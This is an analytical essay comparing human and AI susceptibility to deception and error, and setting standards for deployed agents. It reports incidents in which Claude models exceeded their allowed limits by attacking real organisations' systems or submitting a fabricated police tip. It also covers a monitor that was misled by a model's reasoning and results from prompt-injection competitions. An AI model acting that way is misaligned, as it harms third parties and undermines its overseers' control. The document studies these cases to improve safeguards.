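In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared people and models on individual arguments. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that change their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models played the part of the poster and judged each reply separately.

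Kappa here measures agreement about which replies were persuasive, whether or not they were true. Kappa between each model and the poster ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Even GPT-5.5 matched the poster's verdict on only about 59% of the replies, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed more with one another, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 disagreed with the posters about equally often, on about 46% and 44% of the replies, but in opposite directions. Most of Gemini's disagreements were over replies that persuaded the model but not the poster, while most of GLM's were over replies that persuaded the poster but not the model.

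Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But replies that brought in new material worked better on people, while replies that stayed close to the original post worked better on the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time on average, though there were only about 60 such replies.

The low kappas don't necessarily mean that the models reacted unlike people. Each verdict came from a single poster, and someone else with the same opinion might have reacted differently. Having a second group of people judge the same replies would show how closely two people can be expected to agree.

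### Decoys in health searches

A decoy is an inferior option that makes a similar one look better by comparison. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether an obviously false article would make a more plausible false article seem more credible. Their 540 participants searched for answers to questions about COVID-19 treatments and rated articles from 1 to 5. Some saw search results with the decoy, and others saw a different article in its place. Nine models rated the same material.

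The table gives the average ratings of the plausible false article for people and for GPT-4o, one of the models most consistently affected.

| Treatment | People, no decoy | People, decoy | GPT-4o, no decoy | GPT-4o, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.95 | 3.98 | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 3.68 | 3.62 | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.96 | 4.01 | 3.29 | 3.62 |

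The decoy raised GPT-4o's ratings on all three topics but did not clearly change people's. GPT-4o was therefore more susceptible to the decoy, but even with the decoy present, it rated the false article as less credible than people did.

People also had less contact with the decoy because they chose which articles to open and could skip it, while every model received its full text. Among people who opened the decoy before the other false article, the rating of the other article rose from 3.95 to 4.44 for blood pressure drugs, but the decoy had no clear effect on the other two topics. GPT-4o's result also depended on the set-up. When it judged each search separately, without seeing its earlier ratings, the decoy had a clear effect on only one topic.

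### Psychological myths

Models do much better than people at rejecting some familiar falsehoods. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether each of 50 statements, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, was true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The human results, from an earlier study, were 51% and 63%.

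Every statement on the list counts as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. The models' training data may also have included the debunkings. If so, the scores reflect familiarity with these myths rather than how well the models would reject a new one.

The models' advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included a passage arguing for the myth. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. The models had written these passages on request. People saw no such passages, so the models' higher rates can't be compared with people's.

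### Models asked to imitate people

Several of these results came from models playing human roles. Bouleimen and colleagues told their models to act as social media users, Chen and colleagues told theirs to be the poster, and Liu and He told theirs to be searchers without medical expertise. A model that gives a human-like wrong answer in such a role may be predicting what a person would say, and it might answer correctly when working for a user. Koopman and Zuccon simply asked whether the statements were true, which is closer to ordinary use.

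The role a model is given can greatly affect how easily it is persuaded. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrongly counted 37.6% of the replies as persuasive when playing the poster, but only 8.6% as an observer.

Imitation can also exaggerate real human tendencies. In Griffin and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-3 completed surveys for simulated people, each with a given age, country and political views. As in an earlier study of 7,286 people, a news story was less persuasive when it blamed immigrants and more persuasive when it blamed politicians. But the effects on GPT-3 were six to eight times as large.

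Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people would. Belief in a false health claim and willingness to share it correlated at 0.61 among the real respondents and about 0.93 in the simulated answers. The models also made little use of information about respondents' friends and contacts, though it helped predict what real people believed and shared. Simulated respondents are therefore a poor substitute for a human baseline. A researcher who finds a human-like error in a role-playing model should repeat the test with the instructions the model would have in actual use.

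### Habit and task focus with dark patterns

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, looked at why people and agents fall for deceptive designs. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested six agents running on models from 2024 and early 2025. They also tested 22 people, who did not know what the study was about. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on the other eight by watching recordings. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

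People and agents had trouble with several of the same designs, including harmful default settings, trick questions and hidden information. Tang and colleagues attribute people's failures mainly to habit. Some participants skimmed for anything that stood out, and others registered for an account because websites normally require one. The agents seemed to fail because they focused on finishing the task. Two noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it alone because the task didn't require them to change it.

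The difference between people and agents was clearest when a site slipped an extra item into the basket. Seven in ten people working alone noticed and removed it. All four agents built on general-purpose models failed this task, and one went to the checkout after noticing the extra item.

The evidence for these causes is limited because people explained their behaviour afterwards, and a model's written reasons may not describe what produced its action. The study also used only one website for each design, so it can show that people and agents struggled with the same types but can't provide a kappa across many items of each type.

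Oversight usually helped people avoid the dark pattern. Averaged over the 16 tasks, they avoided it 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time as overseers. Tang and colleagues write that oversight made people less likely to be deceived in 14 tasks, but their figures show improvement in 10, no change in four where everyone already succeeded, and worse results in two. The table shows the five designs on which people alone did worst, and three others for comparison. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

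| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by overseers | Operator's own response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% | Asked the user |
| Forced disclosure | 25% | 50% | Asked the user |
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% | Asked the user |
| Optional registration that looks required | 40% | 25% | Asked the user |
| Trick question | 45% | 82% | Asked the user |
| Extra item in the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
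| Link to an unexpected result | 70% | 92% | Avoided it |
| Social proof | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |

Operator asked the user what to do in exactly the five tasks that people found hardest. Its questions may have drawn overseers' attention to the default setting and the trick question, where they did much better than people alone. In the other three tasks, at least half of the overseers still went along with the design. Asking a person for confirmation offers little protection if the person considers the request normal.

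Some of the improvement probably came from caution rather than from recognizing dark patterns, because overseers often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. Every version of the tasks had a dark pattern, so the study can't show how often overseers would have stopped a harmless task.

### Where a human reviewer helps

In the invoice example, the agent pays 30 fraudulent invoices. If a clerk's errors are unrelated to the agent's, a clerk who reviews those payments will catch about 21 of them. If the clerk makes the same mistake as the agent on 24 of them, the clerk will catch only 6. A human reviewer therefore adds more when people's errors overlap less with the agent's, even if people and the agent have identical error rates.

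These figures depend on the reviewer judging each invoice independently, but seeing the agent's choice can change what a reviewer looks at. Several overseers in Tang and colleagues' study looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. Overseers also reported noticing dark patterns less often than people working alone did. A firm should therefore test its reviewers on the agent's actual work, and include some correct payments to see how many they block.

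A second model may be a weaker reviewer than a person, because models often share errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared generative models on a text-classification task. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of documents both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.52, compared with about 0.13 if the errors had been unrelated. With that much overlap, a second model that also paid 30 of the 100 fraudulent invoices would catch only 9 or 10 of the first model's 30 errors.

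A firm could measure overlap separately for each kind of deception and assign its reviewers accordingly. For example, clerks might be good at spotting an extra item in an order but no better than the agent at noticing a pre-ticked box. In that case, software that clears every optional box before checkout would help more than adding another clerk.

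## What follows when a person would have made the same error

When an AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice, its developer may say that a clerk would have paid it too. Accident investigators examine claims like this with the substitution test, proposed in 1995 by Neil Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus. The investigator asks whether someone with similar training and experience, in the same position and with only the information available at the time, would have acted differently. If not, punishing the individual won't prevent the next accident, because a replacement would probably make the same mistake.

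The psychologist James Reason made the test part of a decision tree. According to Vietnam Airlines' *Just Culture decision tree for determining the culpability of unsafe acts*, the tree helps an organisation decide whether someone's behaviour calls for disciplinary action. In a version by the aviation consultancy Baines Simmons (2005), investigators consider sabotage, drink or drugs, and knowing violations of procedures before they ask whether a peer would have made the same error. If a peer would not have, the person may still escape blame, because an error that results from poor training, poor selection or inexperience is a "system induced error". Traficom's *Decision making chart*, a Finnish version, treats such a case as an unintentional mistake that may show a need for more training.

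Finding that a person wasn't to blame for an error doesn't remove the hazard. In the Second World War, pilots of the American B-17 bomber sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps, because the two controls were close together and looked alike. Any competent pilot might have made the same mistake, but the accidents would have continued without the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis's proposal to give the controls different shapes.

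Disciplining an AI model serves no useful purpose, so for AI the test is mainly useful for showing what to repair. A developer can retrain the model, change its instructions, give it a way to check, or limit what it can do without approval. Often several of these need attention. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) describes accidents as happening when gaps in successive layers of defence line up. A guide from NHS Improvement, based partly on Reason's work, recommends a wider investigation even when illness or substance abuse seems to explain a staff member's actions.

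The result of the test also depends on who applies it. Dekker, in *Just culture*, argues that no act is culpable in itself and that people make it culpable by how they describe and judge it, so it matters who has the power to decide which acts are culpable. An agent's developer has an interest in finding that anyone would have made the same error, while a customer who has lost money has an interest in finding that a person would have avoided it.

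### Hindsight and outcome bias

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group what had happened, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred. Participants then estimated the probability of each outcome. The group that wasn't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate rose from 21% to 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

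Participants still gave too much weight to the outcome when Fischhoff asked them to set it aside. In a second experiment, he asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and in a third, to estimate how other people who didn't know it had answered. The third task is very close to the substitution test, so an investigator who knows that an invoice was fraudulent can't reliably guess what a clerk would have done with it. It is better to show the invoice to clerks who don't know it was fraudulent.

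People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. When participants believed an event had happened, they later tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An employee who says after a fraud "I always thought that supplier looked odd" may be sincere but mistaken.

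Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, participants rated a surgeon's decision to operate despite a known risk of death as worse when the patient died than when the same decision was made and the patient lived. Similarly, a reviewer may consider an agent careless for paying a doubtful invoice that proved false, but efficient for paying an equally doubtful one that proved genuine.

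In an experiment by Mark Alicke, participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They saw him as more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, though the driving was the same. Alicke later argued that biases like this are central to how people assign blame (Alicke, 2000). Someone who dislikes AI, or who built the agent, could be similarly biased when judging the agent's error.

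### A procedure for reviewing one failure

The following procedure keeps the outcome from the people who judge the decision:

1. Choose the last point at which the agent could have avoided the harm, and one or two earlier points.
2. Freeze the record at each point, with everything the agent had received and nothing that investigators learned later.
3. Remove the outcome, any mention of an incident and the agent's written reasoning. Don't reveal whether a person or an AI system did the work.
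4. Mix the record with similar ones in which the normal action was correct.
5. Give the records to uninformed, warned and expert readers, and ask what they would do next.
6. Restart the agent many times from the same points to see how often it repeats the error.

The record must be complete enough for someone else to make the decision the agent faced. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that public material about an incident is often very limited, which makes the incident harder to grade and interpret. If an agent summarises its earlier work during a long task, the record should include the summary it had when it made the decision. A reader who sees the full history instead would have information that the agent had lost.

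Reviewers who can't see the agent's reasoning can't be persuaded by it. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic reported testing an AI monitor on the record of an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real systems while writing that they were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. People may be harder to persuade, but it would be unwise to assume so. Reviewers can read the reasoning after giving their own answers.

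The ordinary records keep readers from expecting a fraud every time, and they show how many genuine invoices each group would refuse. The question should be open, such as "What would you do next?", so that it doesn't act as a warning.

Even with these precautions, someone reading a few records will probably pay more attention than a clerk with 80 invoices to process in a morning, so the results probably overstate how often working clerks would notice a problem. A small group also makes the estimate imprecise. If none of 20 readers notices the problem, the true share who would notice could still be as high as about 14%.

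Restarting the agent many times shows whether its error was typical. People can't really be retested this way because they remember their first attempt. An agent that makes the error in 2 of 100 restarts needs a different response from one that makes it in 95. Evaluators can then compare the reviewers' answers with the agent's error rate rather than with a single action.

### What the readers' answers mean

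| Result | The test item | The model | The surrounding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have known | Can't measure judgement, but can test whether safeguards limit the damage | The error is no evidence of poor judgement | Provide the missing information or limit the possible loss |
| Only warned or expert readers noticed | A hard but fair test | May need a warning, training or a specialist tool | Send such cases to someone who can recognise them |
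| Most uninformed readers noticed | A fair test of ordinary care | Has a weakness that people mostly don't share | Keep the model from acting alone in such cases until it improves |

Readers may all miss a clue that could have revealed the truth. After they have answered, investigators who know the truth should search the record for such a clue, then check whether it also appears in genuine cases. A new bank account on an invoice may look damning in hindsight, but if one genuine supplier in ten has recently changed banks, it is only a reason to verify the invoice.

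When no reader could have known the invoice was fake, retraining the model to reject it could do harm, because the model would also have to reject genuine invoices that look the same. A spending limit or a call to the supplier would help more. When only warned readers noticed, the developer can add the same warning to the agent's instructions, but must then run the agent again to see whether the warning helps. When the model fails where most uninformed readers succeed, the substitution test gives no grounds for excusing the error, though the firm may still be at fault for letting the model pay invoices unsupervised.

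The warranty example shows why the answer is often a matter of degree. The frozen record would contain the user's request, with its $40 limit, and the checkout page, where the ticked box has brought the total to $41. Suppose 22 of 40 uninformed readers would pay, compared with 5 of 40 warned readers and none of 10 former designers of checkout pages. The 55% rate among uninformed readers is close to the rate at which people accepted preselected options in *SusBench*.

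With only 40 readers, the true share of shoppers who would have made the same error could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, so a developer can't be sure that most would have. Reporting the share is more informative than declaring that the agent passed the substitution test. The page deserves much of the blame, since so many people would have paid and the warning helped so much. But the user has still lost $9, and the developer can't redesign the shop's page.

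The readers' reasons can suggest a fix. Suppose that 12 of the 18 uninformed readers who wouldn't pay had overlooked the box but noticed that the total was over $40. Software could check for totals over $40 before every payment, without the model having to recognise the trick. This check would miss the warranty on a $28 kettle, because the total would be only $37. An instruction to clear optional extras would cover both cases if the agent followed it.

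### Anthropic's September report

The September report by Anthropic covers four incidents from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. All four prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet. The models had therefore received misleading information about their setting, although nobody intended this. They gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

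On July 30, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly treated the internet as a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* similarly describes a false statement made by accident to a model that believed it. By September, Anthropic considered this explanation incomplete. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. It also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

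The report makes no comparison with people, but it calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation "negligent", partly because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In Reason's tree, investigators consider negligence only after finding that a peer would have acted differently. Anthropic may well be right about Mythos 5, but it didn't give human security testers the same false statement and the same evidence.

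Anthropic instead compared Mythos 5 with other copies of itself. Each copy saw one piece of evidence from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and judged whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

This comparison reduces the problem of hindsight, because the copies didn't know how the incident had ended. It also shows that the model could recognise the evidence. But the copies weren't given the false statement about internet access, and the question alerted them that the system might be real. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% may therefore come from these two differences rather than from biased reasoning.

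The replays with edited evidence count more heavily against the explanation that the model was simply misled. Strengthening the signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model continued with actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet. If the false belief had been the whole cause, removing most of it should have changed the model's behaviour.

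Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised it had reached a real company's site but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the site was reachable and the name nearly matched. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it acted against the site (69% before and 67% after). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, mostly for actions that only read data, and a stronger note from the operator cut it to zero.

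Opus 4.7's assumption is easier to understand given the false statement that it had no internet access. If that had been true, anything the model could reach would have been part of the exercise, and the prompt set no other limits. Human testers might have reasoned the same way, at least at first, but they might also have stopped when they found real users' data. A human comparison would probably be most useful for this incident.

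### Other models as substitutes

Anthropic also ran something close to a substitution test, in which other Claude models continued the original model's transcript from a point just before the harmful actions. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which the model did not go ahead with those actions on the next turn.

| Incident | Original model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 23% | Mostly 53% to 100% |
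| An internal research model | Near 0% | From near 0% to 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | Mostly 20% to 49%, with Claude Mythos 5.1 at 82% |

Mythos 5 did worse than all the other models on its own transcript, so the situation alone doesn't explain its error. The result for the internal research model is less clear, because Opus 4.7 and the newer Claude Opus 5 also went ahead nearly every time. All of these models come from one company and may share weaknesses, so their agreement doesn't show that a person would have gone ahead too. Each model also took only one turn, continuing a history that another model had written.

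The internal research model's incident also shows why one run is a poor basis for judging a model's behaviour. In the original run, the model identified a company as real, declared it out of bounds and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the original run could easily have concluded that the model reliably stops once it identifies a company as real.

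A fair test with people would have to allow for how long the models had been working. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the latest message was Anthropic's reminder of which systems were in bounds, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed the reminder. Pilots show a similar tendency, which aviation researchers call plan continuation, when they continue with a landing or a route after conditions have changed. A security tester who first sees the record at the critical moment may find it easier to stop than one who has worked towards the goal for hours. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours, so researchers could have some testers work on an earlier part of the exercise first.

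Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and outside researchers could use it for such a test. They would need to change names and other details, because news coverage has revealed the outcome, and recruit people who do this kind of exercise professionally. One group could receive the original false statement, and another could receive the same statement with a warning that the network might be misconfigured. METR is investigating the incidents independently under an agreement with Anthropic, which partly addresses Dekker's concern about who draws the line.

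Some faults in the surrounding system need fixing regardless of what people would have done. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times. In replays of the internal research model's incident, Anthropic added a permitted way to give up, and in every replay the model used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another change, a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model unexpectedly gets internet access.

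### The October reports

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

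According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. The instructions were incomplete, but nothing in the account suggests they were false. The only misleading information in the case was the tip, which the model wrote. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

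A developer therefore can't defend this error by saying that a person would have been misled too. It could still ask whether a temporary worker with the same instructions would have sent the tip. Most people would probably realize that they shouldn't submit an invented example through a police form, but the published accounts of the case don't mention such a comparison. The surrounding system also failed, because Anthropic didn't discover the tip until more than two months after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. That limited the damage, but it doesn't show that the model's judgement was any better.

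Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and that the actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the accidental connection behind the September cases can't explain these actions. Whether the model was misled depends on what the institute had told it about the network and the limits of the exercise. The model took no such actions in the other 34 runs, which suggests that the error was avoidable. To learn whether people would have done better, researchers would have to give human testers the same instructions and access in a copy of the network where they couldn't harm anyone.

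## Setting the standard for a deployed system

Once a firm has measured how often its clerks and its agent pay fraudulent invoices, it has to decide whether the agent may handle real invoices. Under the simplest rule, a human standard, the firm uses the agent if it errs no more often than the people who do the job now. Courts have long judged people against an imaginary careful person, and regulators are applying the same idea to driverless cars. But an error rate that a firm can tolerate in one clerk may be dangerous in software that runs as thousands of identical copies.

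### The case for a human standard

If the firm rejects the agent, clerks will keep reading the invoices and paying some of the fraudulent ones. Suppose they pay 12% of these and the agent pays 8%. A firm that waited for a perfect agent would lose more money to fraud in the meantime. The British government makes a similar argument in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on driverless cars. It proposes the standard of a careful and competent driver and nothing higher, partly because extra requirements would probably delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them.

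This argument depends on what the firm would do if the agent didn't make the payments. It might buy ordinary accounting software that pays only approved suppliers and can't be persuaded by email. It might let the agent read the invoices and have a clerk make the payments. Volume matters too. If the agent is so cheap that the firm has it process ten times as many transactions, an equal error rate means ten times as many errors.

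A human standard also avoids demanding complete resistance to deception, which nobody can deliver. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such deception without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse genuine refunds, and one that accepts them will pay false ones.

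A clerk who has only the email faces the same problem, so some of an agent's errors of judgement are excusable when it can't check the claim before it has to decide. But much of the difficulty goes away if the agent can look up the approval in the firm's own records. A firm therefore can't use the comparison with a clerk to excuse leaving its agent with no way to check.

### Retries and reused messages

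An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

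The same arithmetic applies to a person if each attempt to mislead them is independent of the others, but this is seldom the case. A clerk who has rejected three odd invoices in a morning will probably look harder at the fourth and may warn a colleague. An agent that handles each email with no memory of earlier ones can't do either. This advantage has limits. In a study by Hydari and colleagues, university employees who clicked on one simulated phishing email were more likely to click on the next.

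The attacker can also send one message to many targets. If 1,000 people each have a 5% chance of falling for it and decide independently, about 50 will, and the number will nearly always be between 36 and 64. Suppose instead that 1,000 firms use copies of one model, which always falls for the same 5% of messages and always resists the rest. A message chosen at random will still fool 50 copies on average, but it will usually fool none of them, and one time in 20 it will fool them all.

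But an attacker with access to the model can test messages on it in private until one works, then send out only that one instead of choosing at random. Finding it would take about 20 attempts on average. The expected number of victims rises from 50 to 1,000, although the model's measured failure rate is still 5%.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Models give varying answers to the same message, and firms give them different instructions. People also share weaknesses. At UC San Diego Health, for example, one simulated phishing email fooled 30% of its recipients. A fraudster can test messages on people too, but this takes longer than testing them on a model, and some people will report the attempt.

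A public competition shows how closely real models resemble the identical copies in this example. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents were reading. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, also gave its user no sign of it. Success rates against the 13 models, mostly from 2025, ranged from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

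When the researchers repeated attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, those models fell for at least half of them again. For Claude Opus 4.5, a message that had worked once was therefore about a hundred times as likely to succeed as an average attempt. Models from different companies also shared weaknesses. The 44 attacks collected against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. But attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

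Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. The simple calculation for repeated attempts can also be too pessimistic. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but none succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Newer models may do better. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so the competition can't show whether people would resist the attacks better.

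A test with a fixed set of messages may reveal little about how a system handles an attacker who adapts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that an email assistant fell for less than 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but for 96.7% when an automated attacker kept adjusting the circumstances that its messages described. A firm that has compared its clerks and its agent on a fixed set of invoices has learned how they handle ordinary fraud, but it still needs a separate test with an attacker who adapts.

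### When the machine could do better

A person's limits can also make the standard too low. An agent can compare each invoice with every earlier one from the same supplier in a few seconds, while a clerk with 80 invoices to process in a morning can't. If the firm only requires the agent to match the clerk, the agent's developer has little reason to build that check.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, allows for this difference. A car with such a system must not cause a collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex uses a simulated competent and careful driver to decide which collisions are preventable, but states that the system may be able to prevent some that a person couldn't. The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid. A similar rule for invoices would set the clerks' performance as the minimum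 and also require the agent to make any easy check available to it.

### What OpenAI, Schneier and the *SusBench* researchers want

OpenAI expects attackers to mislead its agents at times, as customers sometimes mislead service staff, and concentrates on limiting the damage. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from a conversation, a separate mechanism is meant to detect this and either block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human employee would have in the same position and to build those. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that this isn't always feasible or affordable. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate for agents.

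Limiting the damage is sensible whatever the failure rate, but controls made for people may not be enough. If each service worker may refund up to $50 without approval, a trick that works on one worker costs the company $50, but the same trick used in 1,000 conversations with an AI agent under the same limit costs $50,000. The limit therefore has to apply to all copies of the agent together. Asking users to confirm is also a weak safeguard when a request looks normal, as several of Tang and colleagues' overseers showed. The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. The comparison is convenient for a company that sells agents, because it makes some failures seem inevitable.

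The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan take a harsher view in their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, calling current language models "far more gullible than people". A drive-through worker wouldn't hand over the cash drawer if a customer included that instruction in an order. They credit this to instincts about risk, norms learned from dealing with other people, and workplace procedures such as asking a manager. They also argue that models lack what they call an interruption reflex, people's tendency to stop and think when something feels wrong.

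The essay supports its comparison with examples, such as an ordering system that crashed after a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, but has no measured human baseline. One of its own examples is a serious human failure, in which a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. In *SusBench*, people and agents avoided dark patterns about equally well, which also doesn't fit a general claim that models are far more gullible. The claim may still be true of planted instructions, which *SusBench* did not test.

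Schneier and Raghavan also call prompt injection unsolvable, but later write that nobody knows whether a model immune to it is possible. They suggest that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. For the drive-through, they would give up "smart" by training the agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager. This is good advice even if people are just as gullible, because tricking a worker does less harm when the worker can't open the cash drawer.

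Guo and colleagues, who built *SusBench*, want agents to do better than people, which could make them excellent delegates. This aim is reasonable, since a user gains little from an agent that buys the same unwanted warranties the user would. But doing better than people is not a sufficient standard for deployment. People in the *SusBench* study accepted preselected extras more than half the time, so an agent that accepted them 50% of the time would do better than people but still perform poorly.

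### The careful and competent driver

Driverless cars are the clearest case of a human standard written into law for a machine. The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Great Britain's roads safer with them than without them. British law already used a similar standard for people, defining careless driving as driving that falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver.

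A competent and careful driver is better than the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles*, the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. Law reform bodies had earlier offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% disagreed, some of them because they wanted a more ambitious standard.

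The current government objects to a higher standard mainly because nobody has defined one. People asked to describe better driving mostly listed the same behaviour as for careful and competent driving. The government therefore proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules and respond to other road users. It believes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

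That step is questionable when the vehicles share software. A fault in reading one kind of temporary road sign might not show up in an authorisation test, but it could affect every car in the fleet on the same day. The Act's second aim covers this risk better because it concerns the total effect on road safety. The invoice firm could adopt both aims by asking whether the agent is as careful as a good clerk and whether the firm as a whole will lose less to fraud.

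A regulator also has to turn "competent and careful" into something measurable. Regulation 157 does this with two mathematical models of a driver. In one model, which covers a car cutting in from the next lane, the simulated driver notices the car once it strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on reconstructions of 38 real incidents in which a driver narrowly avoided a crash.

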